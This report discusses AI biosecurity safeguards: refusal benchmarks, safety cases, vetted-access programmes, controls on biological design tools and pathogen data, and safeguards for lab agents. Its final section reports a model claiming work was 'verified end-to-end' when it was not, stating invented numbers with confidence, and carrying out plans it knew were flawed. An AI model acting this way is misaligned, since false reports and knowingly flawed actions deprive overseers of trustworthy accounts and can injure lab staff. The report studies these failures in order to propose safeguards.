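The overall scores hide a serious gap. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous topic, which *BioTIER* does not name for safety reasons. Even for the four strictest models, this topic accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous questions they answered. A developer who saw only a score of 95% would not know that the remaining 5% was concentrated in a topic where an attacker might need help. Reporting results by type of risk, as GovAI requests, would expose such a gap.

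BioTIER also shows that one company's safeguards can achieve little alone. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 questions it should have refused, so an attacker could get nearly all the answers from that model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. This warning is fair for knowledge that open models already have, but it applies less to the newest abilities, which a hosted model's safeguards can still restrict until open models catch up.

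A good score doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks or a project spread over many sessions, because the benchmark consists of direct, single questions. It also counts wrong answers as failures to refuse, so a low refusal score doesn't prove that the model gives useful help. The benchmark doesn't cover chemistry, though SecureBio plans to add it.

The harmless questions deliberately include many near the boundary, so Sonnet 4.6's score does not mean that it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology requests. Refusing dual-use research raises a public model's score, so the model can do well on both halves of the test and still be useless to a virologist. Reflection has used BioTIER to test its Beam model, an early sign that developers may adopt the test as a common measure. Developers would still need separate tests for jailbreaks and monitoring.

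### Making the whole argument

A developer can bring such evidence together in a safety case, which states a specific claim about risk, breaks it into smaller claims that together support it, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then see which claim has the weakest support.

For Fable 5, the main claim might be that the public release does not significantly increase the chance that people with basic technical training will cause a catastrophe with a known biological weapon. The table outlines how a developer could defend this claim.

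| Supporting claim | Useful evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker fallback model does not provide the same help | Trials with novices using the fallback model, with its own safeguards on | Novices do nearly as well with the fallback model |
| The classifiers catch most harmful requests | Detection rates for each topic, on unpublished questions | A topic that the classifiers consistently miss |
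| Bypassing the safeguards takes more skill or time than these people have | Red teaming by people with similar skills, and bug bounty results | A simple jailbreak that works on many topics |
| The developer will repair a weakness before anyone completes a project | Drills that measure the time from discovery to repair | A project that needs only a few successful sessions |
| These people cannot get the weights | Independent security tests | Someone else steals the weights and publishes them |

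Changing the actor in the main claim can defeat the whole argument. If the claim concerned a determined state, the last supporting claim would fail by Anthropic's own account. The developer would then have to improve its security or argue that the state would gain little from the model.

A safety case also reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's CB-2 decision. The developer has to support the conclusion that a release is safe, so an untested claim counts against release. This works only if the reviewer is willing to reject a weak argument, and a company that reviews its own case has a reason to accept one.

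Developers also have to update the safety case as the safeguards change. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous questions was 15 percentage points lower in July than when SecureBio first tested it weeks earlier, so a safety case that relied on the first score would have been out of date. Developers could rerun their main tests whenever they change a classifier, and decide in advance how large a drop would lead them to restrict access until they had fixed the problem.

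## Access for vetted scientists and defenders

Safeguards strict enough for the public also shut out some of the scientists who could do the most good with a model. AI researchers complained as soon as Anthropic launched Fable 5 with rerouting for biology and chemistry, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The narrower classifiers introduced in August still kept drug developers from using the model for their main work, and relaxing them for everyone would also help people posing as scientists. Trusted access offers a way around this problem by giving vetted users capabilities that the public doesn't get.

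How much a scientist loses without vetted access depends on the field. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Fable 5.2, which is widely available, with Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model that only vetted organisations can use. On a test of scientific research done on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. Many computational scientists would hardly notice the difference, but a virologist might find most of a day's questions blocked. A trusted-access programme for biology can therefore concentrate on a few fields.

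### Whom to vet

A developer can vet a person, an institution or a laboratory. Checking a person's identity and qualifications is simple, but it doesn't show whether anyone around them would notice misuse. An institution can supervise and discipline its staff, but a large university has thousands of people the developer knows nothing about. The head of a laboratory knows its members and projects well, but vetting a laboratory relies heavily on that one person.

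OpenAI combines these levels. Organisations apply to use its mainline models through a form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI has a similar process for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences research. After OpenAI approves an organisation, administrators there give access to approved users. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that one laboratory's approval doesn't extend to everyone with an email address at the same university. It also tells administrators to check all of a user's roles, because one role can grant access that another withholds. A mistake in a university's settings could therefore give access to people who weren't approved.

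To qualify, applicants need good security as well as good intentions, because an honest scientist with poor security can still let an attacker in. In 2025, Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers, checking whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and protected information properly. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it required legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper governance, and a secure environment limited to approved users (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

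### Which capabilities to open

Vetted users don't need every capability. For example, a programme could open BioTIER's dual-use topics to them and keep the most dangerous topics closed. An earlier special-access programme at OpenAI worked roughly this way. Its models gave approved users more detail in dual-use areas but still blocked anything associated with weaponisation.

GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research model. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access.

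OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although GovAI's recommendation to add oversight wherever a programme relaxes a model's restrictions would suggest the opposite. OpenAI may regard the extra review for Research as a substitute for some of the monitoring. If so, a mistake in that review would matter more, because OpenAI would be less likely to catch it later.

### What replaces the lifted restrictions

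When a classifier no longer blocks a request, the developer needs another way to notice misuse. For safety monitoring, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. This may worry drug companies, whose prompts can reveal unpublished research. Anthropic is developing an alternative that runs automated monitoring on prompts and responses stored on the customer's own systems.

A thirty-day retention period is short compared with a weapons project that might last months. A reviewer who became suspicious in the sixth month would see only the most recent part of the work, unless the developer had kept earlier flags or summaries. Keeping flags and summaries for longer would make slow projects easier to detect without storing every conversation.

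Trusted access also makes human review more practical. Suppose 200 laboratories have ten approved users each, and each user holds 100 sessions a month. Reading a random 1% of those 200,000 sessions, at ten minutes each, would take about 333 hours a month, or the work of two full-time reviewers. Reading the same share of 10 million public sessions a month would take more than 100 reviewers.

Reviewers can also compare each session with the approved application, because OpenAI allows only the uses described in it. They can then ask whether a request fits the project rather than whether it sounds dangerous.

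OpenAI also expects customers to do some of the monitoring. Its form asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse.

### Withdrawing access

A developer that suspects misuse has options between a ban and doing nothing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or remove them. Under the policy, triggering a block is not in itself a violation.

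OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. This lets it act before it has proof, which is useful if someone has stolen an account. But an honest laboratory could lose a tool during an experiment, so the developer should investigate quickly and suspend only the affected account where possible. Access that expires with a project or a job would prevent some problems without anyone having to detect misuse.

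A laboratory can lose access through no fault of its own. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign laboratory that depends on such a model therefore has to consider US policy as well as the company's rules.

### The programmes compared

According to HLTH (2026), only selected biology researchers and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, could use Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table compares it with OpenAI's programmes.

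| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | What remains restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals; for Mythos, vetted organisations | Models with safeguards that permit more biology | Adjusted safeguards stay on; Mythos data kept for 30 days by default |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | Mainline models for biology | Only the approved uses |
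| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements | Rosalind 5.5 for everyday research | Its own safeguards and stricter monitoring; internal use only |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass the review for this tier | Models for frontier biology | Its own safeguards; internal use only; separate approval for API access |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams, and small to mid-sized companies | Free API use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work | Project-by-project approval |

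OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026. Laboratories at US universities can also apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which doesn't include API access.

GPT-Rosalind's test results help explain why OpenAI limits who can use it. On an RNA test from Dyno Therapeutics, which also supplied Anthropic's RNA test, the model's best submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts for prediction and around the 84th for design. OpenAI took the best of ten submissions, so a typical one would probably have ranked lower.

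Google DeepMind's arrangements are less developed. A UK government announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, says the company "will look to provide" a new British laboratory with trusted access to frontier Gemini and specialised science models. The announcement states only an intention and gives no eligibility rules for other scientists.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well these programmes work. OpenAI has named Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute among the organisations it works with on GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2's users only as "a set of vetted organizations". Neither description includes the number of applications, approvals or refusals. With those numbers, broken down by country and type of institution, outsiders could see whether the vetting turns away many legitimate scientists.

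### One application, step by step

A six-person virology group at a small American university might want AI to help analyse its data, find out why its cell cultures keep failing, and predict which mutations would let a respiratory virus escape existing antibodies. The predictions could improve a vaccine, but they could also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

A professor in a six-person research group can apply for GPT-Rosalind through the Academic Plan if the university has no enterprise agreement with OpenAI. If it has one, the group has to go through the university's administrators or OpenAI's account team. A reviewer would confirm who the members are and whether the project is genuine, then ask who outside the group would notice misuse. Because the members share most of their work, they can't easily check one another, so the university would have to appoint someone outside the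 group to watch for misuse.

A cautious reviewer could approve data analysis for all six people, and assistance with cell cultures for the four who do laboratory work. The mutation predictions could wait until the university's biosafety committee had approved the experiment. The reviewer might then give the two postdoctoral researchers access to those predictions for six months, with closer review of their sessions.

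Three months later, someone logs in to one student's account from an unfamiliar location and starts asking about an unrelated virus. The developer suspends that account and contacts the professor, while the other five people keep working. If the student's laptop was stolen, the developer can restore access after securing the account and checking what the thief learned. If the student sent the requests and can't explain them, the developer should also look for related activity in the rest of the group.

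### Early access for defenders

People who build defences may need a new capability before it becomes widely available. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for work such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and the development of vaccines and treatments. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI, and that two other organisations are using the model for DNA screening. OpenAI prioritises applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results.

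In October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of public funding. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the government's text, as reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, two companies will contribute up to £200 million more. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.

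The companies are therefore contributing mostly access to their own products, which can't be spent on laboratory staff or equipment. This also makes the lab dependent on the companies, since they control the terms of access. Public money will have to cover most of the physical work, though the government has set aside a separate £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

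Early access helps most with defences that people can build quickly. If open-weight models catch up in about four months, as SecureBio's estimate implies, that might be enough time to improve software that detects outbreaks, but rarely enough to develop and test a vaccine. Vaccine work would have to start before anyone knew which threat a new model made easier, so the best use of a short head start would be work that applies to many pathogens.

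### Objections to trusted access

Vetting is weakest against insiders, since a malicious virologist can make harmful requests look like part of an approved project. OpenAI relies partly on background checks where appropriate and on dividing sensitive duties between people. These measures may catch a student but work less well against a professor who supervises everyone else, so someone outside the laboratory should also receive any alerts.

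Larger programmes also have more insiders and more accounts to steal. If each approved user has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 18% with 2,000 users and about 86% with 20,000. Most incidents would not lead to an attack, but because the risk grows with the number of users, a developer should not open the most dangerous capabilities to everyone it approves.

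To guard against stolen accounts, OpenAI bans sharing credentials and requires customers to report suspected breaches within 24 hours. The deadline does little if nobody notices a theft for weeks. OpenAI's biology terms also make most customers cover certain third-party costs when someone uses their credentials in violation of the rules. This gives institutions a reason to protect their accounts, but a small university may be unable to accept the financial risk.

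Poorer institutions face other obstacles too. The Academic Plan is only for US universities, so the same six virologists in Senegal would need an Enterprise or Business agreement to apply for GPT-Rosalind, unless their work qualified for Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer scientists subscriptions to ordinary models, but these do not include clearance to use restricted biology capabilities. Anthropic's programme, which has an initial 10,000 seats, requires a principal investigator or equivalent to register. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires a recent publication and an eligible institution in a supported country. A regional centre could help by vetting several small laboratories and providing the security staff that none of them could afford alone.

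Private companies also decide who may use an important research tool, and they may have interests of their own. Anthropic has set up a wet lab and bought the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), so it could end up vetting its competitors. Anthropic says the lab is not specifically for drug discovery and that the company is focusing on medical needs that industry would not address. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because an academic group might be studying the same neglected disease.

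The companies have a good reason to keep some control, since they can see suspicious activity and act on it fastest. But they don't need the final say over who qualifies. A public body could set the criteria and hear appeals from rejected scientists, while the companies could still suspend accounts in an emergency. For appeals to work, the companies would have to give that body their reasons for each refusal. OpenAI currently tells unsuccessful applicants to Rosalind Biodefense that it can't provide detailed feedback.

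## Biological design tools and the data they learn from

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet scientists because they run their own models. Biological design tools mostly come from universities, which publish many of them for anyone to use.

### How the tools work

A genomic language model such as Evo 2 learns in much the same way as a chatbot, but from DNA. During training, it predicts which of the four DNA bases comes next in a sequence and adjusts its parameters when the prediction is wrong. Evolution has removed most sequences that don't work, so a model that predicts natural sequences well has learned something about which sequences work.

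Researchers can use such a model to estimate the effect of a mutation. They compare the probabilities it assigns to the two versions of the sequence:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{altered sequence}) - \log P(\text{original sequence})$$

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation damages something important. To design a new sequence, researchers have the model choose one base after another. Protein models work similarly with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Some can design a protein for a particular function, such as attaching to a chosen target.

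Sequences alone may not be enough to teach a model how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people, so developers often want functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a sequence does. These data are expensive to produce, and Pannu and colleagues described their scarcity as a barrier to more capable models.

The best tools can already design working molecules very different from those found in nature. Chan and colleagues report that ProGen, a protein model, designed working enzymes that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones. ESM3 produced a fluorescent protein that was only 58% identical to its closest known relative. AlphaProteo designed proteins that attached to seven targets between three and 300 times as strongly as proteins from earlier methods. Drug developers want such proteins because many medicines work by attaching to a target in the body.

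### From bacterial viruses to human ones

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, have gone from designing molecules to designing whole viruses. They used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design the 16 genomes that became working viruses, with ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria, as their template. The new viruses infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. The team published a preprint in September 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the two institutions said in August 2026 that generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome for the first time.

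This is a long way from designing a virus that infects people. The researchers started from a small, well-studied genome and could test a design by checking whether it killed bacteria. A dangerous human virus would have to replicate efficiently in human cells, spread between people and cause disease despite the immune system. No published study has reported an AI-designed virus that does this.

Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found Evo 2's working designs were closely related to known bacterial viruses. This is only partly reassuring, because a close relative of a dangerous virus could also be dangerous.

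According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI and bioengineering, current tools can help moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but the tools can't invent a virus from nothing or supply the materials to make one. The article describes a company that spent months using AI to redesign the protein coat of a harmless virus for gene therapy. The new coat delivered DNA to 94% of brain neurons in the company's mice. This could lead to treatments for Huntington's disease, but the ability to change which tissues a virus reaches also worries biosecurity experts.

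Others have been more sceptical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the available literature that biological tools posed no immediate risk, but it considered the evidence immature and predates the designed bacterial viruses. In interviews for *Virologist Opinions*, many virologists doubted that biology-specific AI would bring much benefit or risk in the near term, though they expected their views to develop as the technology matured.

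### Why chatbot safeguards fit badly

Refusal training gives a model little basis for deciding whether to refuse a request that states no purpose. Even when a language model writes the sequence, its refusals can be a poor predictor of risk, as they were for protein sequences in SPIKE-Bench, a test that Chan and colleagues cite.

Rules based on computing power have a similar problem. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ operations, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that reported training runs used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ operations. The smallest would take about a day on a single graphics processor. Most models had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, compared with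 40 billion for Evo 2.

Epoch AI considers these tools limited more by data than by computing power. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well computing power predicts their capabilities and risks. A small model trained on the right laboratory measurements could be more dangerous than a large one trained on harmless sequences, and a threshold based on computing power would miss it.

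Developers also give up much of their control when they publish a tool. In Epoch AI's survey, 58% of models came with the code to run them, 46% with their training data and 23% with their weights. Only 3.8% were available solely through a developer's API. A competent group could use published code and data to retrain some of the models whose weights were not released.

Researchers built about one in five of the models by further training an existing model. For 58 of them, the starting point was ESM-2, a family of protein models. Safeguards on the next widely used base model could therefore affect dozens of later tools.

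### How few tools have safeguards

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of all the models and 1.4% of those that were not frontier language models, or about 17 tools. Judging by the percentages for each type of safeguard, about 11 of these tools used safety techniques after training, six filtered their training data and one filtered requests or outputs during use, with some overlap. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov describe an earlier survey, which covered a different set of more than 360 models and found safeguards on fewer than 3%.

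The newer figures may be slightly too low. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of its data from research papers. Its staff checked every model listed as having safeguards, but did not check most of those listed as having none. Many tools, such as one that designs enzymes for washing powder, don't need safeguards.

RAND's risk index gives a better idea of whether the more dangerous tools are protected. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that researchers from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched for tools in eight categories and found 1,131 in 76 countries. They then assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning in need of a follow-up assessment. Several of the Red tools could,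 for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the highest category (61.5%) were fully open source. The index showed no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers were not systematically holding back the riskier tools. Because the researchers chose advanced tools to assess, the results don't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous.

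The index will also become outdated quickly, since most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them. RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings current, along with a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools.

### What each safeguard achieves

Leaving dangerous data out of training is the safeguard with the most direct evidence. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals and plants. ESM3's developers removed viral proteins from the training data for its open version. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks than it would have with the removed data.

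Excluding viral sequences from a model's training data doesn't remove all of its ability to work with viruses. In *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for models trained on DNA and RNA, a model trained without viral sequences was still competitive at classifying viruses. The researchers suggest that it learned from remnants of viruses embedded in other organisms' genomes. Classifying a virus is much easier than designing one, so the result doesn't show that the model could do anything dangerous. Later training can also restore some of the ability that was lost by excluding the data.

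Much of the harm from excluding viral data from training falls on vaccine researchers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. A model that has learned little about human viruses is less useful for that work. The developers of Evo 2 limited the harm by excluding only some viruses, so researchers could still use the model to study viruses that infect bacteria.

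Assessing a tool before release can show the developer whether other safeguards are necessary, though it doesn't make the tool safer. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous abilities, such as predicting which changes would make a virus more transmissible, rather than for knowledge of listed pathogens. A fixed list can't cover viruses that combine traits in new ways.

More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological design tools, have promised to evaluate their systems before release. Yet Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of models, and most of those were frontier language models. Evo 2 was one of the few biological models with an assessment. Tests can also mislead, because a model can do well on some sequence benchmarks by using simple features such as sequence length. A proper assessment takes time and expertise that a small research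 group may lack, but it can spare harmless tools from restrictions.

Gated access requires people to apply before they can use a tool. Chan and colleagues consider this the most important layer, because a developer who keeps the weights can also monitor users and screen designs. *Know your scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for users, while whoever hosts the tool watches for suspicious behaviour over time. Scientists already accept similar controls on human genetic data, but there is little direct evidence about how many malicious users gated access would stop.

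Gated access is expensive for a university group, which may have to run servers and vet applicants long after its grant has ended. It may also become less effective. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, which can already operate some of these tools for a user, may increasingly be able to approximate what restricted ones do.

A hosted tool can also screen its designs for dangerous sequences before giving them to the user. This is difficult because a designed protein may work like a known toxin without closely resembling it. The software therefore has to predict function as well as compare sequences. Companies that check DNA orders have the same problem, and updated software has made them substantially better at detecting such proteins.

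There is little experience with this kind of monitoring for design tools. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 taxonomy described it as only theoretical for biological tools, and Epoch AI's survey suggests that it is still rare. Screening would also wrongly flag vaccine researchers, who routinely work with proteins from dangerous pathogens.

Marking a design could help investigators trace where it came from, though it would not stop anyone from using it. DNA is read in groups of three bases, and several groups can stand for the same amino acid. A tool can therefore choose among them in a hidden pattern without changing the protein. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have tested recent versions of such marks only on computers. It isn't yet clear whether the marks would survive laboratory work, how often they would falsely implicate someone, or whether they would affect how the DNA functions.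 If these problems can be solved, marking would burden researchers little, because they could use the tools as before.

### A proposal to control new data

Excluding data from one model achieves less if other developers can download the same data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 5 February 2026) therefore proposes that governments control access to a narrow set of new pathogen data. The proposal is modeled on medical records, which researchers can often study under rules that protect patients' privacy.

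More than 100 researchers have backed the general idea. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they endorsed the framework itself, but the framework's companion paper says only that they endorsed data controls, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

The companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what a model could learn from the data.

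| Level | What a model could learn | Example of data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Viral genomes and protein structures | Managed access, with records of use and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Measurements of which species a virus can infect | Users with verified identities |
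| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Laboratory measurements of these traits | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | How viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics could become more dangerous than known natural strains | Measurements of variants with enhanced traits | Advance screening of users, in a secure environment with stricter identity checks |

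In a secure environment, researchers bring their software to the data instead of downloading it, and they can take results away only after a check. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way with patient records, though not for large AI training runs. For the most hazardous data, the proposal would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of models trained there.

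The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would then review that decision by a fixed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and would itself review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

Bloomfield and colleagues want this board to be separate from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, because a funder may be too close to the scientists it supports. They want the rules to cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. If Congress doesn't act quickly, the NIH could issue a first version for the researchers it funds.

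### One dataset under the tiers

Suppose the six-person virology group that applied for GPT-Rosalind wants to improve a vaccine against a respiratory virus. It plans to measure how well existing antibodies block 3,000 variants of one of the virus's proteins.

The variants' sequences alone would belong in BDL-1. Once the group linked them to the antibody results, a model could learn about immune evasion from them. If the virus came from a family that infects people, the combined dataset would belong in at least BDL-3. If that family could also cause a pandemic, results for variants that escaped antibodies better than natural strains would belong in BDL-4.

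The professor could not know before the experiment whether any variants would do so. The proposal leaves some doubt about how to classify the data until then, because its definition of BDL-4 covers enhanced variants but its examples include laboratory measurements on pandemic-capable viral families more generally. A cautious committee could classify the data as BDL-4 at first and lower the tier if no variant turned out to be enhanced. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers are preliminary and want the board to specify which viral families and how much data each tier covers.

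A vaccine company could then apply to train a model on the results inside the secure environment. After a check, the company could take out a list of promising vaccine designs, but probably not the model. The group could still publish its general conclusions, and its data on healthy human cells would stay open.

The rules would cover only new data, so they would not affect sequences that developers have already collected. This gap matters less if dangerous abilities depend on new laboratory measurements, as the proposal assumes. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the tiers would need revision if large models could gain dangerous abilities that way. Researchers could test the assumption by training otherwise identical models with and without each type of data.

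### The open-science objection

Critics worry that controls would slow research when it is most urgent. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic response to the proposal, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, researchers around the world were studying how its spike protein attached to human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results. Much of that work might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

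The proposal would let governments lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020, an expert panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Governments could decide faster by agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as a cluster of unexplained infections caused by a new virus. They could then give every verified scientist immediate access without posting the data publicly. This would be slower than complete openness, but governments can't recall data once it is on the public internet.

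Controls could also favour wealthy laboratories, because secure environments with enough computing power are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay to build a shared platform, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. The *Science* article, as quoted by Newsmax, adds that governments should ensure biosecurity concerns don't exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries. A platform funded by the US Congress might not be open to a laboratory in Senegal, or might charge fees the laboratory couldn't afford.

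Supporters argue that controls could help open science in other ways. Shared rules would encourage laboratories to record data in a standard form, making it more useful for training. Developers could also release more of their models openly if the data needed to make them dangerous were harder to get. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

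## Safeguards for scientific agents and automated laboratories

Refusals, vetting and data controls mostly protect against people who want to cause harm. When the danger comes from a scientific agent's own mistakes or unauthorised actions, the laboratory itself has to limit what the agent can do, be able to stop it and check its work.

How strict these controls need to be depends on how much the laboratory leaves to the agent. Even in a laboratory that its owners call autonomous, people may still do much of the work.

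### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

An agent in an automated laboratory designs a batch of experiments, robots carry them out, instruments measure the results, and the agent uses those results to design the next batch. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had used this process to cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The experiments ran in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that people control remotely through software.

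In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 chose recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-up cells and various chemicals, instead of in living cells. The ingredients affect one another, so finding a good recipe takes many experiments. Each plate had 384 small wells, enough for 78 recipes in four copies plus controls. Robots filled the plates and kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, then measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the data, wrote down its hypotheses and designed more plates.

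In six rounds over six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 recipes. The better-known figure of 36,000 covers the whole project. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more of it. The researchers optimised the recipes for this one protein. When they used one of the new recipes to make 12 other proteins, they could detect nine of them.

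Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots and prepared and loaded the materials. When copies of the same recipe gave very different yields, they reformulated some ingredients so the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also bought some of the new ingredients GPT-5 suggested. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, and the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results improved sharply in the next round, but so much had changed at once that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

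Before the robots made anything, software checked the layout of each plate, the controls, the number of copies and the volumes, and that every ingredient was on an approved list. Not all designs passed, so the researchers generated twice as many as they needed. In the first three rounds, a second language model critiqued and scored the designs, but its scores did not clearly predict which recipes would do well.

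According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the software checks ensured that the robots could physically carry out each design. That is different from assessing whether an experiment is dangerous. The list of ingredients probably did more for safety, because only people could add to it, though GPT-5 could request additions.

### Four ways an agent can fail

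The simplest failure is a wrong or unsafe procedure. Smith and colleagues found flaws in two of the 480 plates only after the robots had made the plates, because both designs had passed the software checks. On one plate, GPT-5 had overridden a required volume, which made the total too large. On the other, it had divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein. The second mistake wasted a plate, but a thousandfold error in a reaction that releases heat could injure someone.

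Chemists who tested Mythos 5 also found errors in its arithmetic and in its calculations of how much of each chemical a reaction needed. According to Anthropic, the model presented numbers with the same confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them. The chemists could only tell the difference by recalculating the numbers themselves.

An agent can also claim to have done work that it has not done. Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5 and found 16 in which the model reported work as done or verified when it was not. In one case, an employee asked it to rebuild a revenue report. The model checked the code without running it and described the result as "verified end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the employee ran it.

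These were mostly software tasks, so the rate in a laboratory could be higher or lower. Anthropic also used Claude to find the problems, and Claude may have missed some. If a rate of 16 in 886 applied independently to each of 100 laboratory tasks, the chance of at least one false report would be about 84%. A false report of a purity test could go unnoticed until somebody used the product.

A model sometimes identifies a flaw in a plan and carries out the plan anyway. Mythos 5 did this in Anthropic's biology tests. It also did this in office work, when it used a screenshot tool it had built after recognising that the tool could disrupt an employee's video meeting. Better scientific knowledge would not fix this failure, because the model had already identified the problem. A laboratory could require the agent to record any doubts about a plan, and have software pause the work until a person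 has read them. It could test this safeguard by giving the agent plans with deliberate mistakes.

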